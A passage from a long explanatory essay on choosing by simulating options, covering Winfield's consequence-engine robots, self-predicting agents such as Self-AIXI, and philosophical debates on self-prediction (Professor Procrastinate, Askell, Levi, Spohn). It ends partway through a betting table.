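Step 3 produces a conditional forecast, which is a forecast of what would happen if the chooser took that option. On the two-bulb device each option is a button press, so the response rule R gives the outcome of each. The chooser looks for the option a with the highest score, u(R(a)). A finite list of numbers always has a largest, so the procedure gives an answer for every response rule, after one simulation per option. The chooser only has to evaluate R at each option, which is always possible if the model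 is good enough, whereas a forecaster who has to announce the outcome needs a fixed point.

### A prize for lighting red

Suppose someone offers the chooser £10 if the red bulb lights. The table shows the simulation results under each of the four response rules.

| Response rule | Result of pressing green | Result of pressing red | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant green | green, £0 | green, £0 | either |
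| Constant red | red, £10 | red, £10 | either |
| Identity | green, £0 | red, £10 | press red |
| Negation | red, £10 | green, £0 | press green |

The constant rules are the easiest for a forecaster, but they give a chooser no influence over the outcome. Under negation, any colour a forecaster announces will be wrong. A chooser, however, can control the outcome as well as under the identity rule, by picking the opposite of the colour it wants.

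The chooser also has a correct forecast, as long as it doesn't reveal it. If the prize were for lighting the bulb that matches the button, both options would score zero under negation, and the chooser would learn after two simulations that it could not win. Michael's forecaster tries each label in a learned model and announces the first that comes true, so it is in effect a "what if" chooser that scores its options by accuracy.

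The computer in the domino room could use the strategy too. Its simulation stalled at the arm's movement, which depended on the unfinished forecast. The computer could instead fix that movement as an input. If the arm puts the block in the near slot, the simulation runs to the end and the last domino stands. If the arm uses the far slot, the last domino falls. Because the movement is given, the simulation doesn't have to work out what the computer will do, so it doesn't have to contain the computer's own calculation.

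It also helps that the chooser asks which option has the best result, because the answer depends on the wiring and the prize. The question "What will I do?" can have many correct answers, as it did for the oracle.

### Choosing in a deterministic world

Choosing by simulation means comparing several futures, even though a deterministic world has only one. McCarthy and Hayes (1969) met this as a practical problem in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted a program that could answer questions from a model of the world, and they listed what will happen next as a separate question from what will happen if the program takes a certain action. They wrote that such a program must be able to show that it has alternatives without denying that it is a deterministic machine.

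McCarthy's *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2005) sketches how this could work in formal logic. A function, Result(a, s), gives the situation that follows if someone takes action a in situation s. It covers every possible action without specifying which one occurs, so it describes a branching tree of futures. Under another formula, the actor takes whichever action leads to the situation the actor prefers, which selects one branch. In McCarthy's example, greedy John prefers any situation in which he is richer. One action would leave him with $2 million and the other with $1 million, so the formulas imply that he takes the first. An outsider can therefore derive John's act in advance, even though John chooses by comparing two situations, one of which will never occur.

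McCarthy calls this a simple form of free will, and whether a system has it depends on how it chooses its actions. A program that plays noughts and crosses by comparing the results of its moves has it, but one that makes exactly the same moves by looking up each position in a table does not. This is a much more limited idea of freedom than the one most philosophers argue about, but it distinguishes the "what if" strategy from other ways of producing the same behaviour.

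Drescher (2009), in the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, describes a similar chooser in a virtual world. The world is a computer program, so its starting conditions and rules fix everything that happens in it. An agent in this world has fruit to its right and a cliff to its left. It works out that it would get the fruit if it moved right and fall if it moved left. It prefers fruit to falling, so it moves right. Drescher calls a machine that chooses its actions this way a choice machine, and thinks people are choice machines too.

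On this account, choosing is a kind of computation, and it can take place in a deterministic world. A computer really adds up a list of numbers even though the total was already fixed. Drescher's book *Good and Real* makes the same point about a motor, which really exerts force even if the laws of physics had already determined that it would.

Drescher argues that simulating a move to the left is useful even if the agent was always going to move right, which would make moving left impossible. The agent never moves left precisely because it worked out where that would lead. An agent that skipped the reasoning because it considered the future already fixed would be more likely to go over the edge. A designer who wanted agents to achieve their goals would therefore make them compare their options, and evolution could favour such agents for the same reason.

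This shows that the reasoning is useful, but it doesn't explain how an impossible act can have definite consequences. Part of the explanation is that moving left is impossible only given everything about the agent, including its program and preferences. The agent's model can leave those out. It contains a cliff, some fruit and a body that can go either way. McCarthy likewise says that the situations a chooser compares are approximate descriptions, not complete states of the world. In the virtual world, the programmer can even check the result by pausing the program, moving the agent left by hand and watching it fall.

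Drescher admits that he has no formal theory of what he calls the "would be-if" relation, which connects a supposed act to what would then be the case. One difficulty is deciding what to hold fixed. In his example, a past state of the universe has property P if the laws of physics lead from that state to his right hand being up exactly a billion years later. The state a billion years ago therefore had P if he raises his hand now, and lacked P if he keeps it down. He concludes that he has a choice about whether the past had P, although he can neither change the past nor cause anything in it.

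A simulation that starts from the present and inserts the act can't show this, because it leaves the past unchanged. In effect, it allows one small break in the laws of nature at the moment of choice, then follows them from there. This doesn't change the scores in the cliff and bulb examples, but it can matter when someone has already used facts about the past to predict the choice. A chooser that reasons by proving things about its own program has another difficulty with supposing acts it will not take.

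### Robots that simulate before they move

*Robots with Internal Models* (Winfield, 2014) describes a design for robots that use the "what if" strategy to stay safe. An ordinary controller drives the robot, and a "consequence engine" runs alongside it. The engine contains a simulator with models of the robot, its surroundings and anything moving nearby. A tracking system sets the simulator to match the real scene. The engine runs the simulator forward with one possible action, records the result, resets the simulator and tries the next. When it has tried them all, it passes the results to the controller, which picks an action.

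The simulated robot uses a copy of the real controller, so it steers and avoids obstacles as the real robot would. Each simulation supplies the action to test, and the simulated robot does not run a consequence engine of its own, which prevents an endless series of simulations inside simulations.

In Winfield's simplest example, a robot has a wall to its left and a hole straight ahead. The simulator predicts that the robot would hit the wall if it moved ahead and left, fall into the hole if it went straight on, and be safe if it moved ahead and right or stood still. The engine excludes the two unsafe moves. The controller then chooses to move ahead and right, because standing still would bring the robot no closer to its destination.

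Winfield then replaces the wall with a person walking towards the hole. The engine now gives each action two danger scores, one for the robot and one for the person, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). He chose these scores as illustrations and did not measure them.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |
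| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses among the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead and right, and the slow collision stops the person from reaching the hole. A robot that considered only its own safety would have moved left or stood still.

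Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, tested the idea with small wheeled robots called e-pucks. A second e-puck stood in for the person. The hole was a virtual square, 60 centimetres on each side, which the second robot could not detect. The rescuing robot repeated its simulations every half second on a nearby laptop. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in each half second it could simulate about 30 possible actions for 10 seconds each.

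When alone, the robot reached its goal in every run without entering the hole. When the second robot headed for the hole, the first left its path and drove in front of the second, whose collision avoidance then turned it away. This also worked every time.

### Two robots to save

The researchers then added a third robot, so that two were heading for the hole from the same distance. They deliberately gave the rescuer no rule for choosing between them. Winfield's Robohub article *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) gives the results of the 33 runs.

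| Robots saved | Runs |
|---|---|
| Neither | 14 |
| One | 16 |
| Both | 3 |

The rescuer had time to save at least one robot, but sometimes it set off towards one, detected the other, turned towards that one, and reached neither in time. In the other runs, small differences in starting positions and timing helped it. If one robot appeared to be in danger slightly earlier, the rescuer was already on its way before the next round of simulations, and occasionally it saved that robot soon enough to save the other too.

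A fixed rule for ties would not prevent this, because when two scores are nearly equal, a small movement can change which is higher. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015), in *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, blame the robot's lack of memory, since each round of simulations started with no record of what the robot had just decided. They add that remembering the first decision and sticking to it would be "just as bad", because the robot could then no longer change its decision.

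That seems too harsh, at least for these runs. The rescuer saved 22 robots, 16 in the runs where it saved one and six in the runs where it saved both. If it had saved exactly one in every run, it would have saved 33. Sticking to a decision has disadvantages if the situation changes, but the robot could switch only when the new option scores better by a clear margin. Its simulations also followed each action for 10 seconds, although the real robot would choose again after half a second. This raises the separate problem of what a simulation should assume about the chooser's later choices.

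### The corridor trials

In *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018) gave a robot the harder task of crossing a two-metre arena while five other robots moved around in it, each going straight until it met an obstacle. They counted the robot as in danger whenever another came within 22 centimetres. They compared the consequence engine with a simpler controller that headed straight for the far end and turned aside only when its sensors detected something a few centimetres away. Each controller made 54 runs with real robots and 88 in a simulated arena.

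| Trials and controller | Share of time in danger | Distance travelled | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robots, simple controller | 25.2% | 1.93 m | 19.6 s |
| Real robots, consequence engine | 2.0% | 2.65 m | 31.6 s |
| Simulated robots, simple controller | 22.3% | 1.93 m | 25.3 s |
| Simulated robots, consequence engine | 0.3% | 2.45 m | 35.8 s |

The engine greatly reduced the time in danger, but the real robot took about 60 per cent longer to cross and travelled 37 per cent further. Winfield's account of the trials on Robohub, *Simulation-based internal models for safer robots* (2018), gives the average danger with the engine as zero. That is nearly true of the simulated runs but less accurate for the real ones.

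The comparison favours the engine in one respect, because the robot with the engine received every robot's position from a motion-capture system. The simple controller avoided collisions, but it could not keep 22 centimetres from the other robots because its sensors did not reach that far. A fairer test would have given it the same positions and a rule to turn away from anything nearby. The trials show that the "what if" strategy can work in real time on cheap hardware, but they do not separate the benefit of simulating from the benefit of better information.

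The difference between the real and simulated trials is informative too. In the simulated trials, the same program ran both the robot's predictions and the world they were about, so the predictions were nearly perfect. Real motors and wheels do not behave exactly like their models, and the share of time in danger rose from 0.3 to 2.0 per cent. (The researchers discarded simulated runs in which a robot got stuck on a wall or another robot, a fault that affected 10 to 20 per cent of simulations and did not occur with the real robots.)

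### How many options a chooser can try

A robot can't simulate a move to every point on the floor, so Winfield and his colleagues laid a grid over part of the arena and considered only moves to its points. In the corridor, the robot had 34 possible actions, according to Robohub. To save time, it ignored destinations and other robots outside an area around itself, and ran about nine simulations at each step. The best move might lie between two grid points, but a robot that chooses again every half second can change direction on the way.

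Planning several moves ahead takes much more computation. With 30 options at each of three steps, there are 30³ = 27,000 sequences to try. If each takes 10 simulated seconds, a simulator running at 600 times real time needs seven and a half minutes. Blum and colleagues avoided this by keeping to a single action throughout each simulation, and they list the growing number of sequences as an unsolved problem for robots with more complex behaviour.

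The strategy can also choose only from the options on its list. The robot beside the hole might do best to sound an alarm, but its four options cover only where to move.

### When the model is wrong

A simulation can go wrong because the model starts from the wrong state or because its state changes incorrectly over time. Blum and colleagues compared simulated paths with the paths real robots took, and found that the typical error grew steadily with the length of the simulation. They think most of the error came from the tracking system, whose map of the arena was rotated by about three degrees, and not from the simulator. Frequent updates help because a robot about to meet another then has to predict only the next moment or two.

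A consequence engine that only excludes actions can make a robot less safe if it makes two mistakes at once. Suppose the controller would have turned right, which is safe, but the engine wrongly excludes the right turn and wrongly allows the robot to go straight on. The robot then falls into a hole that it would otherwise have missed. Winfield argues that such an engine cannot make a robot less safe, but the argument considers each mistake separately. Wrongly excluding a safe action makes the robot more cautious than it needs to be, and a robot without the engine could have taken the wrongly allowed unsafe action anyway.

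The argument doesn't cover the robot that protects people either. That robot sometimes collides with someone on purpose, so it could bump into a person who was in no danger if it wrongly predicted that they were about to fall.

Errors also do more harm than their average size suggests, because the chooser picks the option with the highest score. Suppose ten options are equally good, and each simulated score is independently one point too high or one point too low, with equal chances. The highest score will be a point too high unless all ten are too low, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening. If the options are not equally good, the chooser may take a worse one because its score was too high. Adding options therefore increases both the chance of finding a good one and the chance of being misled by an error.

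Other choosers are especially difficult to model. The robot in the corridor assumed that the others would carry on as they were unless they met an obstacle, which was true because none of them had a consequence engine. Blum and colleagues expect that two robots with such engines would behave like pedestrians who meet on a pavement and keep stepping aside in the same direction. Each would move out of the way, find the path clear, and move back. They suggest that small random differences would probably break this cycle, but they didn't test it.

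### While the simulation runs

The world keeps changing while a predictor simulates its options. At its top speed of 10 centimetres a second, the corridor robot could travel five centimetres in the half second between decisions, so its simulations described a scene that had already changed slightly. It could correct for this by first predicting where everything would be when the simulations ended, then comparing its options from there. To do that, it must predict how long its own simulations will take, which is easy if it always stops after half a second.

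Slower simulators have a more serious problem. Winfield mentions a simulation of a complex humanoid, ECCE-Robot, that ran at about a quarter of real time, so looking 10 seconds ahead would take 40 seconds for each option. A simpler model runs faster but predicts less accurately, and Winfield suggests that a robot might adjust the level of detail to the danger it perceives. It could also start simulating only when something nearby begins to move, he suggests, and slow down while simulating.

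The chooser also has to decide how far ahead to simulate. If the simulation is too short, it ends before the robot reaches the hole. If it is too long, errors build up and every option eventually leads to some danger, so a robot that refused all dangerous options would never move. The corridor robot adjusted the simulation length for each action, between 7.5 and 15 seconds. When an action seemed safe, the robot looked 50 per cent further ahead next time. When an action seemed dangerous, the robot cut the time by 20 per cent and immediately ran the simulation again.

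Sometimes even one simulation takes too long. McCarthy notes that people often practise an action so that they can respond without comparing alternatives. He also contrasts the blink reflex, which protects the eye without any comparison of results, with deciding whether to walk through bushes where a branch might hit the eye. A walker has time to compare the results before entering the bushes, but not once a branch is swinging towards the eye.

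## What should a simulation assume about the chooser's own later choices?

The corridor robot simulated each action as if it would not choose again before the simulation ended. This assumption does little harm if the robot can easily correct each choice. But when a plan has two or more steps, the value of the first step can depend on what the chooser does next. A chooser that simulates each option therefore still has to forecast its later choices, though it doesn't have to forecast its current one.

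Suppose a delivery robot can take the main road, which makes the parcel late and scores 6 points, or a shortcut that leads to a fork. Turning left at the fork gets the parcel there early and scores 10 points, while turning right leads to a dead end and scores 0. If the robot will turn left with probability p, the shortcut is worth 10p points on average. The robot should take the shortcut if p is above 0.6 and the main road if p is below 0.6, so the best first move depends on the forecast of what the robot will do at the fork.

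### Three ways to fill in the second move

Backward reasoning assumes that the chooser will pick the best option at every later step. The simulation starts with the last choice and works back. At the fork, left scores 10 and right scores 0, so the robot will turn left. That makes the shortcut worth 10 points, so the robot takes it. This reasoning is correct if the robot will still have the same goals at the fork, and enough information and time to pursue them. If its camera works badly at night and it turns left only half the time, the shortcut is worth 5 points and the robot should have stayed on the main road. Backward reasoning is also slow for long plans, because it has to examine every later choice.

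A rollout is cheaper. It simulates each first move and then lets a fixed, simpler policy make all the later choices, where a policy is a rule that says what a chooser does in each situation it may meet. Let Q(a) be the average score if the chooser takes option a now and follows the policy afterwards. If the policy itself takes option a with probability π(a), its own average score is

V = Σ π(a)Q(a).

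An average can't be higher than the largest number in it, so the best Q(a) is at least V. Taking the best first move and then following the policy is therefore at least as good as following the policy from the start.

The same is true if the chooser runs new rollouts at every step. Its last choice is at least as good as the policy's, so the choice before that leads to something at least as good as what its rollouts simulated, and so on back to the first move.

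This argument depends on accurate simulations, and it doesn't guarantee that the chooser will come close to the best plan. Suppose the simple policy is to toss a coin at each junction. The shortcut scores 5 in the simulation, and the policy averages 5.5. The robot takes the main road for 6 points, which beats the policy's average. But it could have earned 10 by taking the shortcut, because at the fork it would have run its simulations again and turned left.

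The simulation can also forecast the second move from past behaviour. If the robot turned left at eight of the last ten similar forks, the shortcut is worth about 8 points, and if it turned left at three of them, about 3. This method accounts for bad cameras and bad habits, but a low estimate can go uncorrected, because a robot that expects to turn right avoids the shortcut and never finds out whether it would still turn the wrong way at the fork.

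### Learning from somebody else's behaviour

Forecasts from past behaviour can also go wrong if the behaviour was someone else's. A program trained to predict chess masters' moves can play chess by making the moves it predicts. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) describe two faults in such choosers. They consider models trained on records of many players, with each record marked as a success or a failure. To get a good move, a user sets the marker to "success" and has the model predict the player's next move.

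Predictor-policy incoherence is a fault in which a model chooses its first move as if a less competent player would make the later ones. In one example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses.

Suppose the model learns from players who choose at random. A quarter of those who start with a diamond win, by choosing two more, and half of those who start with a heart win. Two thirds of the winners therefore started with a heart, so the model starts with a heart two thirds of the time. But when it starts with a diamond, it always wins, because every winner who started that way played diamonds in the next two rounds. The model already predicts the random players perfectly, so a larger model or more records of the same kind would not help.

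Training the model on its own winning games does help. The model starts a third of its games with a diamond and wins all of them. It starts the other two thirds with a heart and wins half of them. Half of its winning games therefore start with a diamond, so the retrained model starts that way half the time. Each further round doubles the odds of starting with a diamond.

| Player | Chance of starting with a diamond | Chance of winning |
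|---|---|---|
| Random players | 50% | 37.5% |
| Model trained on random players | 33% | 67% |
| After one retraining | 50% | 75% |
| After two | 67% | 83% |
| After three | 80% | 90% |

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining approaches the best possible play in any finite game that pays a win-or-lose reward at the end, provided that the original players had some chance of making every move. The proof goes from the last move to the first, as backward reasoning does. The last moves improve first, and once the model plays them well, its records reflect how good the earlier moves are when good play follows.

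### Mistaking one's own guess for evidence

The other fault, auto-suggestive delusion, arises from facts hidden from the model, and Ortega and colleagues had described it in 2021. For example, an expert trader might know whether a share is about to rise or fall, buy or sell accordingly, and always make a profit. A model trained on the trades and profits, but not on what the expert knew, correctly learns that a profit follows whether the expert buys or sells. When the model trades for itself, it has to guess, so it makes a profit only half the time. But it still predicts a profit every time, because it treats its own purchase as a sign that the share was about to rise.

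Language models may make this mistake when they write. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The guess becomes part of the text the model continues from. In its training data, people who named an author usually knew who it was, so the model may continue as if Maxwell were certainly the author.

Retraining corrects the mistake because the model's own trades don't depend on the hidden fact. About half of its recorded purchases led to losses, so a model trained on those records learns the true odds. This works only if the records include the actual result of each trade. Training on the model's own guesses would not be enough.

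Douglas and colleagues tested this with a simulated padlock that has 15 two-way switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the correct settings of the other five changed at random. The model learned from experts who always knew the full code, then retrained on its own attempts, with failures marked. The researchers measured how far its forecasts of whether the lock would open were from the true chances, with 0 meaning no difference. Retraining made the model much better at predicting when it would fail, reducing this measure from 1.39 to 0.18, but its success rate rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent.

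They also trained a small model on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, then retrained it twice on games it had played against a random opponent. A win scored 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0.

| Model asked to play like a winner | Score when going first | Score when going second |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After one retraining | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| After two | 0.83 | 0.68 |

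The improvement is clear, but it's less clear that reduced incoherence caused it. Their measure of incoherence compares the model's moves when it is set to win with its moves when it is not. When the model went first, measured incoherence fell from 4.5 to 4.0 after the first retraining, then rose to 4.6 after the second. They note that their theory guarantees lower incoherence only after unlimited retraining. They didn't test full-scale language models, but they suggest that the usual methods for turning such models into assistants may work partly by training them on their own outputs.

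### Self-AIXI

A chooser can also learn continuously from its own behaviour. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) studies an idealised agent of this kind called Self-AIXI, which is based on an earlier agent, AIXI. AIXI uses Solomonoff induction to learn about its environment and plans by searching through every possible future, which no real computer could do. Self-AIXI predicts its own later moves instead of planning them.

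Self-AIXI has one set of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy. After each action, it gives more weight to the policies that made that action likely. To choose its next action, it simulates each option, assuming it will then behave as its weighted policies predict, and takes the option with the highest average score. This is a rollout that uses the agent's own predicted behaviour as the simple policy.

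Each choice is at least as good as the predicted policy, by the argument about averages. The agent then learns from its record of these choices to predict its own improvements, so its next simulations assume a more capable later self. Suppose the delivery robot first estimates a 50 per cent chance that it will turn left at the fork, which is too low to justify the shortcut. If it always turns the correct way at similar forks on other routes, its estimate should rise, and the shortcut becomes the better choice once the estimate passes 60 per cent. MuZero, a family of game-playing programs, learns similarly, by training one part of the program to predict the moves that its search will select.

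Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI if two conditions hold. First, its hypotheses about itself must include the policy it actually follows. They assumed this without proving it, but *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* have since shown how to satisfy the condition with reflective oracles, which are hypothetical machines that programs can query about programs like themselves. Second, the agent's later play must be, roughly, nearly as close to optimal after actions it avoids as after actions it takes. Catt and colleagues conjectured that this holds except in some exotic cases. A practical approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three of five test environments and matched it in the other two.

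*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* disproves the conjecture. Its theorem describes an environment in which Self-AIXI never learns to plan as well as it could, even though its hypotheses include the truth. The same can happen to an agent that plans any fixed number of steps ahead and predicts its own behaviour after that. For example, if the delivery robot starts out almost certain that it will turn right after the shortcut, and no other route gives it evidence to the contrary, it will stay on the main road forever. The theorem relies on a specially chosen way of measuring how simple each hypothesis is, so it shows that these agents can fail but not that they often do.

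One remedy is to make the agent occasionally act at random. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) criticises the assumptions in the original proof and adds this kind of exploration to Self-AIXI. The robot would then sometimes take the shortcut, turn left at the fork and correct its estimate. The agent becomes nearly optimal without the extra assumptions, but its continued random moves keep it from being fully optimal. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also considers agents that plan further ahead as they gain experience, and so rely less on predictions of their own behaviour.

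These results suggest that retraining a model on its own games can't correct its estimate of an option it never takes. This limit is easy to miss in the card game because the random players sometimes start with a diamond. The model trained on their games does too, so its own games show how well it plays afterwards. If it always took the option with the higher predicted score, it would start with a heart every time, and its games would never show that it had undervalued the diamond.

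### Forecasting oneself as part of the world

Self-AIXI keeps its hypotheses about itself separate from its hypotheses about the world. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* are embedded predictors, so each of their hypotheses describes a whole universe, including everything the agent does in it. Suppose the delivery robot considers three deterministic universes:

- with weight 0.5, it takes the main road and scores 6;
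- with weight 0.4, it takes the shortcut, turns left and scores 10;
- with weight 0.1, it takes the shortcut, turns right and scores 0.

Taking the main road would rule out the last two universes and leave a score of 6. Taking the shortcut would rule out the first and leave weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on the others, for an average of 8, so the robot takes the shortcut. Every action is already fixed in each universe, but the robot chooses as if its action decided which universe it lives in. It has to give every possible action a nonzero probability, because it couldn't work out what would follow from an action it was certain not to take.

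Because each hypothesis covers both the agent and its surroundings, an action can count as evidence about something it doesn't cause. If the robot has the same program as another robot nearby, choosing the shortcut is evidence that the other will choose it too. This inference is sensible when both actions come from the same program. The model that traded shares made a similar inference by mistake, treating its own purchases as evidence that the price would rise when only the expert's purchases indicated that.

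An embedded predictor can correct such mistakes by observing what follows its own actions. If its hypotheses include the true universe, its predictions of what will happen, including its own behaviour, eventually become accurate. But this doesn't guarantee accurate predictions of what would have followed from options it never took.

### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers debate the same problem about people. In 1986 Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described Professor Procrastinate, whom an editor invites to review a book. He is the best person for the job, so the best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it. If he declines, someone less qualified will write one. If we give these outcomes 10, 0 and 6 points, he faces the same decision as the robot.

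Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, think that what the professor ought to do now depends on what he would actually do later. He would not write the review, so he ought to decline. Possibilists think it depends on what he could do later. Nothing prevents him from writing the review, so he ought to accept and then write it. On the actualist view, his laziness seems to excuse him from a duty that a more diligent professor would have, while on the possibilist view he ought to accept even though accepting will lead to the worst outcome.

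The possibilist's answer matches backward reasoning, which assumes that the later self will choose well. That assumption is false as a forecast about this professor, but possibilists don't intend it as a forecast. They don't think he should treat his own future choice like a robot's bad camera, because he can write the review, whereas the robot can't help turning the wrong way.

### When self-prediction becomes an excuse

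In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, White thinks both sides are partly right. He imagines a friend who has come into money and says he will probably gamble it away. The friend agrees that he should save it, but insists he is only predicting what he will do. White objects that the friend is speculating about something he should be deciding.

But White thinks people also have to plan for their own faults. It would be best to call your mother on Mother's Day and be kind, but if you know you will probably say something cruel, you should send her an email. The philosopher Berislav Marušić would call this prediction evasive, because it treats your words as if they were not up to you. White replies that you are predicting only that a resolution you make now won't last. What you say on the phone will still be your choice, and you will be responsible for it.

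A simulation can account for such predictions by weighting each outcome by its probability. If Professor Procrastinate has a 30 per cent chance of writing the review, accepting is worth 3 points and declining is worth 6. White thinks this method permits too much. He describes Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets and has been told one by a friend. Pierre reasons that since he will let it out eventually, he may as well tell people now, while it will make him popular. If his forecast is right, telling now has the better result. But Pierre is using the disloyalty he expects of himself to excuse being disloyal now, whereas the person who sends the email is trying to limit the harm from a bad temper.

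White proposes a rule that separates the two cases. When you expect to fail at the best plan, you may choose the second-best, but not for reasons that the best plan would have required you to set aside. Being a loyal friend would have required Pierre to give up the popularity, so he can't count that popularity in favour of telling. Not hurting your mother is also a reason to make a kind call, so it can count in favour of the email.

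White doesn't put his rule into numbers, but it can change the result of a calculation. Suppose declining is worth 6 points to Professor Procrastinate, 5 for someone else's review and 1 for avoiding the editor's reminders. If he has a 55 per cent chance of writing the review, accepting is worth 5.5 points, so declining scores higher in an ordinary calculation. White's rule leaves out the point for avoiding reminders, because he would have to put up with them if he were going to write the review. Accepting then scores higher, by 5.5 points to 5.

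The rule allows some doubtful uses of self-prediction. In one of White's examples, Patty is trying to give up smoking but keeps an almost full pack of cigarettes because she will probably start again, and keeping it would then save her about $10. Avoiding waste doesn't conflict with giving up, so the rule permits her reasoning. White suggests that people should perhaps give special weight to steps that help them succeed, such as throwing the pack away, but he isn't sure this needs a separate rule. An ordinary calculation can include the higher chance of relapse from keeping the cigarettes.

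For it to do so, the forecast of the later choice has to depend on the first move. Professor Procrastinate might accept and ask the editor to collect a draft from him on Friday. If that raised his chance of writing the review from 30 to 80 per cent, accepting would be worth 8 points instead of 3, and he should accept.

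## Can a chooser know its choice before making it?

Professor Procrastinate decides whether to accept the invitation by forecasting whether he would write the review. He doesn't have to forecast whether he will accept, because that is what he is deciding. But a chooser may still have a forecast of its present choice, because it knows its own habits, can read its own program, or has heard from someone else what it will do. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can hold such a forecast and still be choosing. Some simple programs make obviously bad choices when they reason about their own choices in this way.

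### MacKay's breakfast

Donald MacKay thought that choices stay "logically indeterminate" until people make them, but he did not claim that the brain is mysterious. In *Man as a Mechanism* (1960), he set out to treat the brain and nervous system as something to study in the same way as the heart or the lungs.

MacKay's argument assumes that every belief makes some physical difference to the brain. Suppose a scientist with a complete description of your brain works out that you will choose porridge over prunes for breakfast, and tells you. If you believe it, your brain changes, so the description and the calculation based on it are out of date. If the scientist corrects for this change before telling you, the correction alters the message, which changes your brain in a different way, and so on without end. MacKay concluded that no such forecast is binding on you until you have made up your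 mind, whereas an astronomer's forecast of an eclipse is binding because anyone who accepts the theory and the data has to accept the date. He used this test to separate voluntary actions, such as choosing breakfast, from involuntary ones, such as sneezing and blinking.

MacKay's argument works for a forecast of every detail of your brain, for the same reason that Popper's calculating machine could not keep its description of itself up to date. But "porridge" is a much coarser forecast, and believing it changes your brain without necessarily changing your breakfast. If you like porridge and have no wish to prove anyone wrong, you will choose it whatever you hear, so the scientist doesn't need to recalculate after telling you the forecast. The argument holds better for someone who would choose porridge after believing the forecast and prunes after rejecting it, because that person would make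 no mistake by rejecting it. Many voluntary choices are not like that, so the test doesn't separate voluntary actions from involuntary ones.

### Bob and the prediction machine

Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, describes a machine that predicts what people will do next with 99 per cent accuracy, as long as they don't see its predictions. Bob is a rebel. If someone gives an act of his a probability of 50 per cent or more, he doesn't do it, and if they give it less than 50 per cent, he does. The researchers decide to show Bob the machine's prediction. Three assumptions now conflict:

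- Prediction: some process f accurately predicts the outcome of every process.
- Rebellion: some process g takes in a prediction of its behaviour and always does something else.
- Co-implementation: g can run with f inside it, so that Bob uses the predictor as part of his own deliberation.

Askell compares the ways to resolve this puzzle with the standard answers to others. People usually resolve the halting problem by giving up its version of Prediction, since no program can tell for every program whether it will stop. They usually resolve the grandfather paradox by giving up its version of Rebellion, since a time traveller cannot kill his own grandfather. Few people give up Co-implementation, because nothing seems to prevent the researchers from showing Bob a screen, and it would be odd if the machine broke down every time they tried.

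Bob could also be his own prediction machine, very good at forecasting his acts and inclined to do the opposite of what he forecasts. Askell thinks Rebellion is easier to doubt here, because Bob may be unable to stop himself from forming an accurate forecast between deciding and acting. Suppose he decides to have tea and so expects to have it. He can defy that forecast by switching to coffee, but then he expects to have coffee. Whichever forecast he holds when he acts is right, because he has no time left to defy it.

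Askell concludes that even someone with full information cannot always predict a free chooser who doesn't act at random. Askell thinks this limit need not worry us much, because it arises only when the prediction affects the act.

*Initial Thoughts on Dissolving "Couldness"* goes further, using the diagonal proof to argue that a program that chooses cannot know its choice in advance. It suggests that this ignorance is what having several options feels like. The author published the post with a note that he does not currently endorse it. The proof shows only that no single method works for every program. The post concedes that some programs work out their choice in a subroutine and then return it, and a commenter adds that people can prove many facts about how particular programs behave. So a chooser without Bob's habits could know its choice early, though perhaps it would then no longer be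 deliberating.

### Can you give your own options probabilities?

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi think that people cannot forecast a choice while deliberating about it. Levi's slogan for this is "deliberation crowds out prediction." Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the claim. In the weak form, people who are choosing do not give any of their options a probability of 0 or 1. In the strong form, which Spohn and Levi defend, they give their options no probabilities at all.

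Both theses concern only the options someone is choosing among now. Levi lets people forecast their later choices just as they forecast other people's, so the delivery robot may estimate how it will turn at the fork while it decides whether to take the shortcut. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi words the weak thesis differently, requiring that every option remain a serious possibility, meaning that nothing the chooser fully believes rules it out. An option with a probability of 0 can meet this requirement, much as a dart can land on an exact point of a board even though the chance of hitting that point is 0.

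Spohn's best-known argument is about bets. Philosophers often measure people's probabilities by the bets they would accept. Someone who thinks rain has a 70 per cent chance should be willing to pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and to sell it for 70 cents or more. The person's betting rate for rain is this 70-cent price divided by the $1 prize, or 0.7.

Suppose a diner prefers white wine to red, and would order red only if it gained her more than $4. Someone offers to sell her a ticket that pays a prize if she orders red.

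| Price | Prize | Price ÷ prize | Profit if she orders red | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $15 | 0.67 | $5 | Buys the ticket and orders red |
| $4 | $6 | 0.67 | $2 | Refuses the ticket and orders white |
| $95 | $100 | 0.95 | $5 | Buys the ticket and orders red |

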